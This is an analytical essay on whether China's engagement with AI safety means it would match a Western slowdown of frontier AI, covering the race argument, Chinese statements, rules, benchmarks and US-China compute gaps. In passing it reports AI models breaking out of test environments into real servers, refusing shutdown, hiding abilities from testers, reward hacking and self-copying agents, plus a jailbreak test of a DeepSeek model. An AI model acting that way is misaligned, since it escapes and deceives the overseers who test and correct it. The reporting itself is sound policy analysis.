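# Whether China's engagement with AI safety means it would match Western restraint

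## The argument that slowing down hands the lead to China

Only the United States and China have companies competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are some months behind American ones such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Researchers, politicians and lately the American companies have proposed that developers slow down, because they fear that stronger systems could escape human control or help people cause mass harm. A common reply in Washington is that China would not slow down and would take the lead.

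Some people who argue that slowing down hands the lead to China have supported this by claiming that China ignores AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The Chinese state, companies and researchers have since said and done a good deal about AI safety, from speeches to binding rules. It is harder to tell whether this engagement would make China more likely to hold back if Western countries did.

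Restraint here means deliberately developing or deploying AI more slowly, or less, than one could. A country that slows because it cannot get enough chips is not showing restraint. Pacing, the mild form of restraint that people argued over in 2026, means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whereas a moratorium would halt development. The lead is the gap between the best American and the best Chinese systems, measured in months of normal progress. If the lead is six months, Chinese developers working at their usual speed would need six months to match today's best American systems.

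In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They have gaps. According to *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the law covers chip sales but not remote access, so Alibaba and ByteDance could reportedly train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Unlike restraint, which China would have to choose, export controls slow China whether or not it agrees.

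### The argument in three premises

The case against slowing down comes out most clearly as three premises:

1. If the West slows and China does not, China takes the lead.
2. A Chinese lead is worse than the risk that slowing would reduce.
3. China would not slow.

Together, these premises imply that the West should not slow down, and the argument needs all three. If premise 1 is false, slowing does not cost the lead. If premise 2 is false, the lead may be worth giving up. If premise 3 is false, both sides could slow together and neither would gain on the other. Premise 3 must also mean that China would not slow even if the West did, or credibly offered to. China is going fast now, but so are American companies, so its current pace is little evidence of what it would do if the West slowed or offered to.

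Premise 3 is a forecast, and some people support it by claiming that China does not care about AI safety. Brian Tse's 2025 op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, sums up this attitude as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" and says that it pervades American policy and technology circles. Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, was writing to rebut the idea, so the wording is an opponent's. The implied reasoning is that only a government worried about AI would slow down for the sake of safety, and China's government is not worried, so it will not slow down.

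If the claim about China's government is wrong and the government does worry about AI, Premise 3 loses one of its supports, but it could still be true. A government can worry about a technology and still press ahead, for the sake of its economy and its army, or because it expects its rival to press ahead too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts an American example: researchers alarmed by the pace of progress at OpenAI left to found Anthropic, which went on to build some of the most capable models in the world.

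The inference is also unreliable in the other direction. A government with no interest in AI safety might still agree to slow down in return for something it wanted, such as chips. Showing that China does not ignore AI safety therefore removes one reason to believe it would not reciprocate (hold back because the other side has held back or promised to), but refuting that belief would take further evidence.

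Chinese carelessness can also serve as a reason for premise 2, which adds to the confusion. If Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, a Chinese lead carries a higher risk of catastrophe. In Time in 2023, Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, described the argument that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, for example in China, may shape the future instead. This argument gives no evidence of how China would respond to an offer.

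### Who has made the argument, and on what grounds

American worry about an AI race with China is older than the proposals to slow down. Transformer dates it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon cited this worry to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would cause American firms to fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, would let China take the lead.

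Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a16z, had already made the general case in a June 2023 essay on the firm's website. "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance," he wrote, and he ended, as Fortune (2023) reported, with "We win, they lose." He argued from rivalry with an authoritarian state, holding that China's Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling populations and intends to spread that use abroad. His argument did not depend on whether Chinese engineers are careful. Andreessen could also easily accept Premise 2, since he denied that AI could turn on humanity. If slowing down averts no disaster, almost any loss of position is reason enough not to do it.

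In January 2025, just after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). In an accompanying letter, which Scale AI published, Wang wrote that China's government spends about ten times as much as the American government on implementing and adopting AI, and that Chinese models, more than a year behind in 2023, had since closed much of that gap. He did not accuse China of neglecting safety, and one of his five requests was for federal standards for testing AI systems.

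Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, states premises 1 and 2 much more fully. It describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens export controls, stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and holds a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, it does neither, and China catches up or nearly does. Anthropic objects to the second future mainly on political and military grounds. It argues that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers, and that capable AI could remove that limit on repression. A new military capability could be deployed in weeks. And if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software vulnerabilities by itself, China's government would have had first use of it.

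Anthropic also uses Chinese safety practice as secondary evidence. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic grants that more and more Chinese researchers are concerned about the risks, but complains that their concern has not yet changed practice enough. It argues from these figures that a close race would make everyone less careful, which bears on premise 2. Its support for premise 3 is mostly about motive. It says the Communist Party badly wants to lead and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors.

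By September 2026 the argument was being used against an actual proposal, a call for pacing from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which other leading laboratories had backed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted some guardrails but warned against losing the American edge over China, according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). His argument rests only on rivalry. It is also a little odd, because he added that companies should slow down by themselves if they want to, and a voluntary slowdown would use up the same lead as a compulsory one. He also seemed to think agreement with China was possible, since he expected Trump and the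 Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another" on AI.

Amodei accepts part of the argument himself. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Amodei is appealing to Chinese carelessness, which again supports premise 2.

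These advocates relied less on the charge that China ignores safety than its prominence suggests. Andreessen, Wang and Johnson did not use it, and Anthropic and Amodei used it mainly to explain why a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Proof that China takes AI safety seriously would not refute most of what they said.

### Objections to premises 1 and 2

Premise 1 needs a qualification, because a West that is ahead can slow by up to the size of its lead without being overtaken. Amodei's proposal relies on this. The larger dispute is about how much a lead matters. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that their effects on national power took decades to arrive. Electricity changed armies slowly,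 mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also finds that China is slow to spread new technology through its economy. For instance, Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud computing companies. If Ding is right, China could have the better model for a year and gain rather little from it. Stefan Bauschard, a writer on AI and education, makes the related point that "the lead" is ambiguous, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI at work in more factories.

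Comparisons with electricity are weakest where AI needs the least new equipment. A model that finds flaws in software can be useful to an attacker almost at once. Ding concedes some of this, though he doubts that attackers will gain more than defenders. He also allows that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development. Much of the case for urgency depends on that possibility, but he discusses it only briefly.

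Ding objects to premise 2 because he thinks Anthropic offers only two futures and treats AI as though a political system were built into it. Many people expected the internet to make countries democratic, and it did not. He sees no better reason to expect Chinese AI to make them authoritarian. He is also unconvinced that a large American lead would be safer. Bauschard adds that such a lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and tempt it to act while it still could.

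*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) had earlier attacked the same premise from another side, by asking whether AI development was an arms race at all. At the time, people worried about AI mostly dismissed slowing down as hopeless, and the arms race was one of their main reasons. In Grace's simple model, a side loses 1 unit by building, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each side then does better by building, whatever the other does. But if building by anyone also has a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case each side loses 10 units, the best move is to do whatever the other side does. If the other side holds back, building loses 1 unit in expectation and holding back loses nothing. If the other side builds, building loses 6 units in expectation and holding back loses 10. With these payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance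 of destruction is below 45%, and never when it is above 90%.

Grace acknowledges that she made the numbers up. She claims only that it is far from obvious that racing is worthwhile, even from a selfish standpoint. She also gives the natural reply that if the other side is going to build anyway, and its values are worse, even a small chance of surviving and winning may justify the race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) returns to the point, using the image of cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates to illustrate that everyone's hurrying does not show that anyone should.

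In the middle range of Grace's model, what one side should do depends on what the other side will do, so even someone who fully accepts premises 1 and 2 has reason to slow down if China would too. That leaves premise 3, the only one about China's response. The American debate tends to overlook a point Grace made in 2022, that if fear of China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both countries slow down and expect the United States to agree.

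## What China's engagement consists of and what it has cost

Chinese officials, scientists and companies have produced a great deal on AI safety since 2024. Some of it came from the Communist Party's journal and some from professors with no power over any laboratory. It also varies in how much anyone gave up. Someone who issues a warning gives up almost nothing, while a company loses users when a rule closes its popular service. For premise 3, the most telling sacrifice would be a frontier developer in China training a weaker model than it could have, or training it later, for the sake of safety.

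Chinese officials use the word "safety" broadly. The Chinese term, *anquan*, also means security, and much of what regulators do under that name concerns what chatbots say about politics. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the authorities still concentrated on information security and content control rather than catastrophic misuse or AI systems escaping human control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further, arguing that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A long list of Chinese AI safety rules may therefore include few precautions against disaster.

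### Official statements

The sternest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") that frontier models, the most capable of their day, already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, each round faster than the last, AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and even threaten human survival. This came as some surprise because Beijing had dismissed American talk of AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering" only two months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

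*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called Qing's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet. Some Chinese readers take Qing's term to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve a runaway process, but Qing names a threat to human survival under either translation. The more serious doubt is whether the essay reflects a shift in policy, since it can be read as the journal's own view. Qiushi's website ran the passage again on 27 November in a shortened version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"). The editors evidently stood by it, but their support falls short of government action.

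Qing mentions human survival in only one sentence of a long essay, which also discusses faked recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems, and military software that leaves commanders less time to decide. The proposed remedies are mostly administrative: tools for tracing software flaws, early warning, emergency response, and red lines that keep AI under human control. Qing also wants reasonable room for industry to experiment, objects to unilateral export controls, and never calls for slowing down. Qing recommends starting international cooperation with low-sensitivity topics such as disaster relief and public health monitoring. This suggests that an agreement on frontier models would not come early, since limits on the strongest systems would be among the most sensitive topics the two countries could discuss.

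An earlier commentary on the same website is more explicit about development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?"), responded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong argued that the world must still by no means refuse to develop or use AI, and should speed up governance while it does so. Zhong also asked the world's leading AI companies to fit the necessary guardrails and pursue research prudently, which is the closest either writer comes to asking for restraint.

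More senior officials have also spoken, but in more general terms. Xi Jinping attended the Shanghai conference for the first time in July 2026. Qing lists four points from his speech, of which the first was open, innovation-driven development and the second was awareness of risk and keeping AI safe and controllable. In early 2025 one of China's seven top officials warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI, according to a copy of a Concordia AI newsletter on Longterm Wiki. That warning is more relevant to pacing than the Qiushi essay is, but it didn't commit China to anything.

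Some in the Chinese system are less alarmed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very capable AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The Qiushi essay may mean that official opinion has shifted since then, or only that different bodies hold different opinions.

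### Scientists' declarations and technical research

Chinese scientists have gone further than officials in asking for limits. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, met in Shanghai in July 2025. Participants, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed a statement calling on governments to require safety assurances from frontier developers and to agree on verifiable red lines. Yao is among China's most eminent computer scientists, so officials may well listen to him, but he cannot bind them. The signatories gave up little beyond their time and some of their standing.

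Other expert bodies have closer ties to the state. In February 2025 leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up to study and test advanced models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-run forum, has proposed a system centred on the United Nations, with cross-border evaluations, early warning and emergency response. Such a system would help countries notice a dangerous model, but would not by itself stop anyone from building one.

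Chinese researchers do substantial technical work on AI safety, which is strong evidence that some people in China care about it. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the preceding six months, and identified 11 research groups that wrote a large share of them. The groups studied how to make models forget dangerous knowledge, how people could misuse AI in biology and chemistry, and how to test models for power-seeking. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes more recent work, including safer models for protein design and measurements of how readily AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) copy themselves.

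This kind of research requires skilled people and computing power, and Chinese laboratories are short of chips. Several people at the 2026 conference told Asia Society that American chip restrictions harm safety because they leave laboratories with less computing power for testing. They are probably partly right. But laboratories still choose how to use the chips they have, and Asia Society also found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a legal duty rather than a research priority. Some safety research makes models both safer and more useful. Concordia AI's newsletter has covered, for example, DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task.

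### Company commitments and published tests

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed AI Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated the commitments, according to China Daily's account of the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the science by a large group of experts. The commitments are voluntary, so judging them requires looking at what the companies did afterwards.

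Testing by outsiders has been uneven. In April 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, launched a safety benchmark, or standard set of tests, with headings such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". Jeffrey Ding recalls in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that when he later checked three Chinese safety benchmarks, only CAICT's still had regular updates. Those updates had also shrunk, and the one for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

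On 10 February 2026 CAICT widened the scope again, releasing a second version that added frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* calls it the most comprehensive overhaul so far. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT then invited companies to register for a new round of tests. But CAICT had mostly withheld model names from its earlier results, so a company that did badly faced little embarrassment. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described another state-led benchmark, which deals with more ordinary faults such as data leaks and hallucinations.

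Chinese companies have published little about their own tests. The 2025 count was 3 laboratories in 13, and Anthropic reports that none of the 13 disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 that found Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests in those areas far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls on them, so it had reason to choose unflattering figures.

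A comparison from July 2026 supports the same conclusion, though it is not a new count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) named five companies, all American, that had published and updated fuller safety frameworks, which are documents setting out what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also said the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. Chinese companies are therefore behind on disclosure, but the standard set by the American companies is not very demanding.

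By the autumn of 2026 some Chinese companies were doing more than the older count implies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 in September, and in October a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for offensive hacking. A staged release makes a model available step by step, so that problems can surface before everyone has it. The staged release and the Kimi curbs are the closest Chinese frontier companies came to restraint, but both limited the use of models the companies had already trained.

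Such limits are hard to keep once a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, because anyone can download them, run the model and remove its safeguards. On 23 September Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), listed GLM-5.3 among the Chinese models whose full weights were public. He also credited it with the world's best score on one test of finding software vulnerabilities. If Zhipu staged the release because of that ability, the precaution lasted only a short time.

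### Domestic rules

The Chinese measure that caused the most disruption was the country's first rule on AI companions, chatbots built for lasting emotional relationships, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that China's two largest AI platforms shut down their customised personas that day, after ten days' notice, and that millions of users lost characters they had formed relationships with. FDD's *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026) adds that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all removed or restructured companion features. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, sees the rule as consistent with China's history of censorship, but also credits regulators with recognising a real danger.

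This was restraint, since companies deployed less AI than they could have and gave up products people wanted. It also shows how fast the state can get large companies to withdraw a product. But the rule doesn't affect how capable the underlying models become, so ByteDance can close every persona on its platform and still train its next model on schedule.

A less prominent rule affects AI development more directly. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures on 2 April 2026 that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects in advance. A truly independent committee could delay or stop a training run. It is unclear whether any company would let its own committee do this, and there is no known case of a frontier model being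 delayed this way.

Other legal changes do less to restrain developers. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI found no new legal requirements in it. In October 2026, Concordia AI also concluded that new Chinese export controls on AI would not end the release of open weights. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so a developer can comply with them without slowing its work at home.

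The Chinese state has so far preferred guidance to law on frontier risks. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has updated it every year since 2024 under the direction of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the regulator had not rushed to issue more binding laws and used these updates to keep its influence.

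Each version of TC260's framework has taken frontier risks more seriously than the last. Version 2.0 (2025) warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the admission but found the remedy unsatisfying, since TC260 proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from such models. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260 published on 14 September, goes much further. It states that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments into real systems.

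The same drafters call the promotion of AI innovation and development the "first priority". They promise a tolerant attitude to research, with room for trial and error, and they list foreign export controls among the safety risks, because these could cut off China's supply of chips and software. In an interview carried in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Gets Another Upgrade"), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained that the framework is guidance and not mandatory law. He added that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, which gives it some force in a country where companies depend on regulators' goodwill. He did not expect it to hold back innovation.

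### International proposals

China's largest international proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization. The government proposed it at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks. The organisers also released a global plan for AI governance there, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* covers. Xi repeated the proposal that autumn, though details remained sparse. The organisation was established in Shanghai in 2026. Qing presents it as China's answer to calls from developing countries, and the TC260 framework gives it a role in aligning countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards.

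China puts money and diplomatic effort into the organisation, and in return gets a headquarters in Shanghai and influence over standards that other countries may adopt. The organisation's stated purposes include spreading AI as well as governing it. It could one day house an agreement on frontier models, but founding it did not require China to accept any limit. Talks with Washington have not produced a limit either. Lee (2026) observed in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that after Xi's visit in September 2026, neither side had agreed to slow anything down.

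### Whether any of it slowed a frontier model

None of these items restricted capabilities. No Chinese rule capped the size or ability of a model, and no Chinese company announced that it had limited a model's abilities or delayed its training for safety reasons. A laboratory may have done so in private, and an ethics committee may have turned a project down, but the public record shows no pause. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), in July 2026, and DeepSeek released the full version of V4 Pro in August. Zhou concluded in September that the gap with the United States was still narrowing.

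What restraint there was fell on deployment, in the companion rule, the staged release of GLM-5.3 and the curbs on Kimi.

| Kind | Example | Cost to China | Did it slow a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statement | Qiushi essay on threats to human survival, November 2026 | Almost none | No |
| Scientists' declaration | Shanghai statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, July 2025 | The signatories' time and some of their standing | No |
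| Technical research | Nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month in Concordia AI's 2024 count | Skilled people and scarce computing power | No known case |
| Company commitment | AI Safety Commitments of 17 companies, December 2024 | Small, since they are voluntary | No known case |
| Company release decision | Staged release of GLM-5.3, September 2026 | Later access for some users | Its release, but not its training |
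| Binding rule on products | AI companion rule, July 2026 | Services that millions of people used | No |
| Binding rule on research | Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Administrative work and possible delay | It could, but no known case |
| Official guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Small, since companies need not follow it | No |
| International proposal | World AI Cooperation Organization, founded 2026 | Money and diplomatic effort, in return for influence | No |

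## What it would mean for China to reciprocate

Reciprocity means that one side restrains itself because the other has shown or promised restraint, and stops doing so if the other goes back to full speed. If China slowed a frontier model for the sake of safety, that alone would not be reciprocity.

Suppose American companies halve the computing power they use to develop new models, and Alibaba then postpones a training run. Alibaba has reciprocated only if it could have trained on time, would have done so if the Americans had not cut back, and would start the run if they sped up again. Outsiders can see the postponement but not the reason for it. They could judge the reason more easily if Beijing had announced in advance that Chinese developers would slow down when American ones did.

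### What reciprocity is not

China sometimes adopts caution for its own reasons. Regulators wrote the AI companion rule to deal with a problem at home, and they would presumably keep it whatever American companies did. Such caution has an advantage over reciprocity because it does not lapse when a rival speeds up. If China's government capped the size of models because it feared losing control of them, premise 3 (that China would not slow) would be false even though China was not reciprocating. But Washington could not count on its own slowdown to bring about such a cap.

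Agreeing to talk is not reciprocity either, since a country can attend talks without holding anything back. Diplomats can meet for years while both countries train models as fast as they can. Talks still matter because one side could use them to make an offer of restraint.

China and the United States can accept the same narrow rule on AI without limiting how capable their models become. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This kind of agreement seems closer to reciprocation because both sides accept the same limit, but the rule covers only one use of AI, and both countries can fully comply while building the most capable models they can.

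An unintended slowdown is the hardest kind to distinguish from reciprocity. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. The delay was an unintended result of a deliberate choice of chips. If American companies had been slowing down at the time, an optimist in Washington might well have mistaken it for reciprocity.

### What China would match

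The most obvious restraint for China to match is a limit on training compute, the computing power used to make a model. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, suggests that companies could pace themselves by capping the compute they use for research while still selling their existing models. China would match this by imposing a similar cap. A cap would not stop developers from finding better training methods, although Anthropic argues that finding them also takes a great deal of compute.

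*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations written before Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, proposes a cruder limit: the United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each could build. According to the post, self-improving AI systems would need huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. The limit would also restrict ordinary services, since the same data centres can train models and serve customers.

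Limiting the use of AI to build AI would more directly address what people on both sides fear. China's governance framework warns about recursive self-improvement, and so do the American calls for pacing. A rule might restrict how many AI agents a laboratory can assign to research, or require a person to approve each experiment. But engineers already write code with AI assistants, and it is hard to say when that becomes AI building AI. The limit would also constrain American companies more, because they have more chips and so can run more AI agents for research.

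Release dates are a poor guide to capabilities, although their visibility makes them tempting to match. *America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, notes that companies could slow the public release of new abilities without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. If both countries delayed releases by six months, each could spend those months training the next model.

Incident reports would be easier still to reciprocate. Parrack writes that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its AI agents. Chinese companies could report misbehaviour by their own agents, and both countries would learn from the reports. But this exchange of information would not be restraint, because nobody would be developing or deploying less AI.

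The two governments may also value frontier training and deployment differently. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). If he is right, a cap on frontier training would hinder Beijing's plans less than a limit on deployment would. That might make China readier to accept the cap, but it would also give Americans grounds to complain that China had given up little. Chinese companies, however, may be more ambitious than the policymakers Chan describes.

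### Equal rates and equal ceilings

Even if both countries agreed on what to match, equal restraint could mean two things, because one of them is ahead. Both could slow to the same speed, which would preserve the gap between them. Or both could accept the same ceiling, in which case the leader would wait there while the follower caught up.

In an illustrative example, country A leads country B by 8 months of normal progress. At full speed, each country advances 12 months' worth in a year. A then runs at half speed for 12 months and advances 6 months' worth. A's new lead is its old lead plus its own advance minus B's.

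| What happens over 12 months | A advances | B advances | A's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| A slows and B keeps full speed | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| A slows and B matches its rate | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| A slows and B does not match, but has less to copy | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Both accept a ceiling at A's starting level | 0 | 8 | 0 |

If B keeps full speed, A still has a small lead after a year, and B catches up after 16 months. People who warn that slowing down hands over the lead have this case in mind. If B matches A's rate, A keeps its lead and both countries get more time for safety work.

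The same bargain looks worse to Beijing because it would keep China in second place for longer. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, described Dario Amodei's call for pacing as an effort to protect the American lead. If both countries advanced at the same rate, pacing would have that effect, whatever Amodei's motive. An equal ceiling would remove the complaint, but the United States would have to give up the lead that American politicians say they must keep. Each government could therefore offer in good faith to match the other, but have in mind terms that the other would refuse.

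Negotiators could call a treaty equal if it let each country add the same amount of compute or if it let each grow by the same percentage, but the two would affect the American lead differently. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If each adds 1 unit, the totals become 10 and 2. The absolute difference is still 8 units, but the United States now has five times as much compute as China instead of nine times as much. If each grows by the same percentage, the ratio stays at nine to one and the absolute difference widens.

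In the fourth row of the table, B slows because it is behind and has less to copy. This is the follower effect, in which a country behind the frontier slows without deciding to. B's progress falls by a third, just as it would if B had chosen to match part of A's slowdown. The models B releases might not show which had happened. Its use of chips would be more revealing, because a country that is holding back leaves some chips idle or moves them to other work, while one that merely has less to copy still runs every chip it has.

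### The size of the lead

The example's eight-month lead is close to current estimates. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts the lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind.

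Moonshot AI has claimed a much smaller gap, saying that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations disputed this in the think tank's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments, though he agreed that K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models differ partly because progress is uneven. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a 2026 newsletter post, explains that companies release models weeks or months apart and that two models rarely have exactly the same score. The measured gap therefore depends on whether an analyst compares a Chinese model with the next American model above it or the next one below. The post's preferred method is to draw a smooth line through each country's results and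 measure the distance between the lines.

A month on the calendar can also differ from a month of normal progress. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with public weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. But it estimates that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier was probably moving faster than its long-run trend in 2026. A slowdown would make the same gap look longer. If both countries progressed at half speed, a follower 8 months of normal progress behind would need 16 calendar months to reach the leader's present level, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the lead had doubled.

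### The compute gap

The United States is much further ahead in compute. Parrack puts its advantage at about nine to one and Wang at roughly seven to one. Anthropic cites a projection of about eleven to one if Washington tightens its controls.

The gap in chip production is wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Chinese developers have more compute than Huawei's output implies, because they also use American chips, some smuggled into China and some rented in data centres abroad.

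Huawei's data centre complex in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates these ratios. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment on the buildings, and from that worked out how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. They estimated the site's capacity to be equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and even the top of the range would be only about an eighth. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

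Horinger is not small by the standards of a few years ago. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that OpenAI needed about 25,000 processors to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. It also reports that experts expect training a frontier model to take up to millions of chips by 2030, which would leave a site like Horinger far short.

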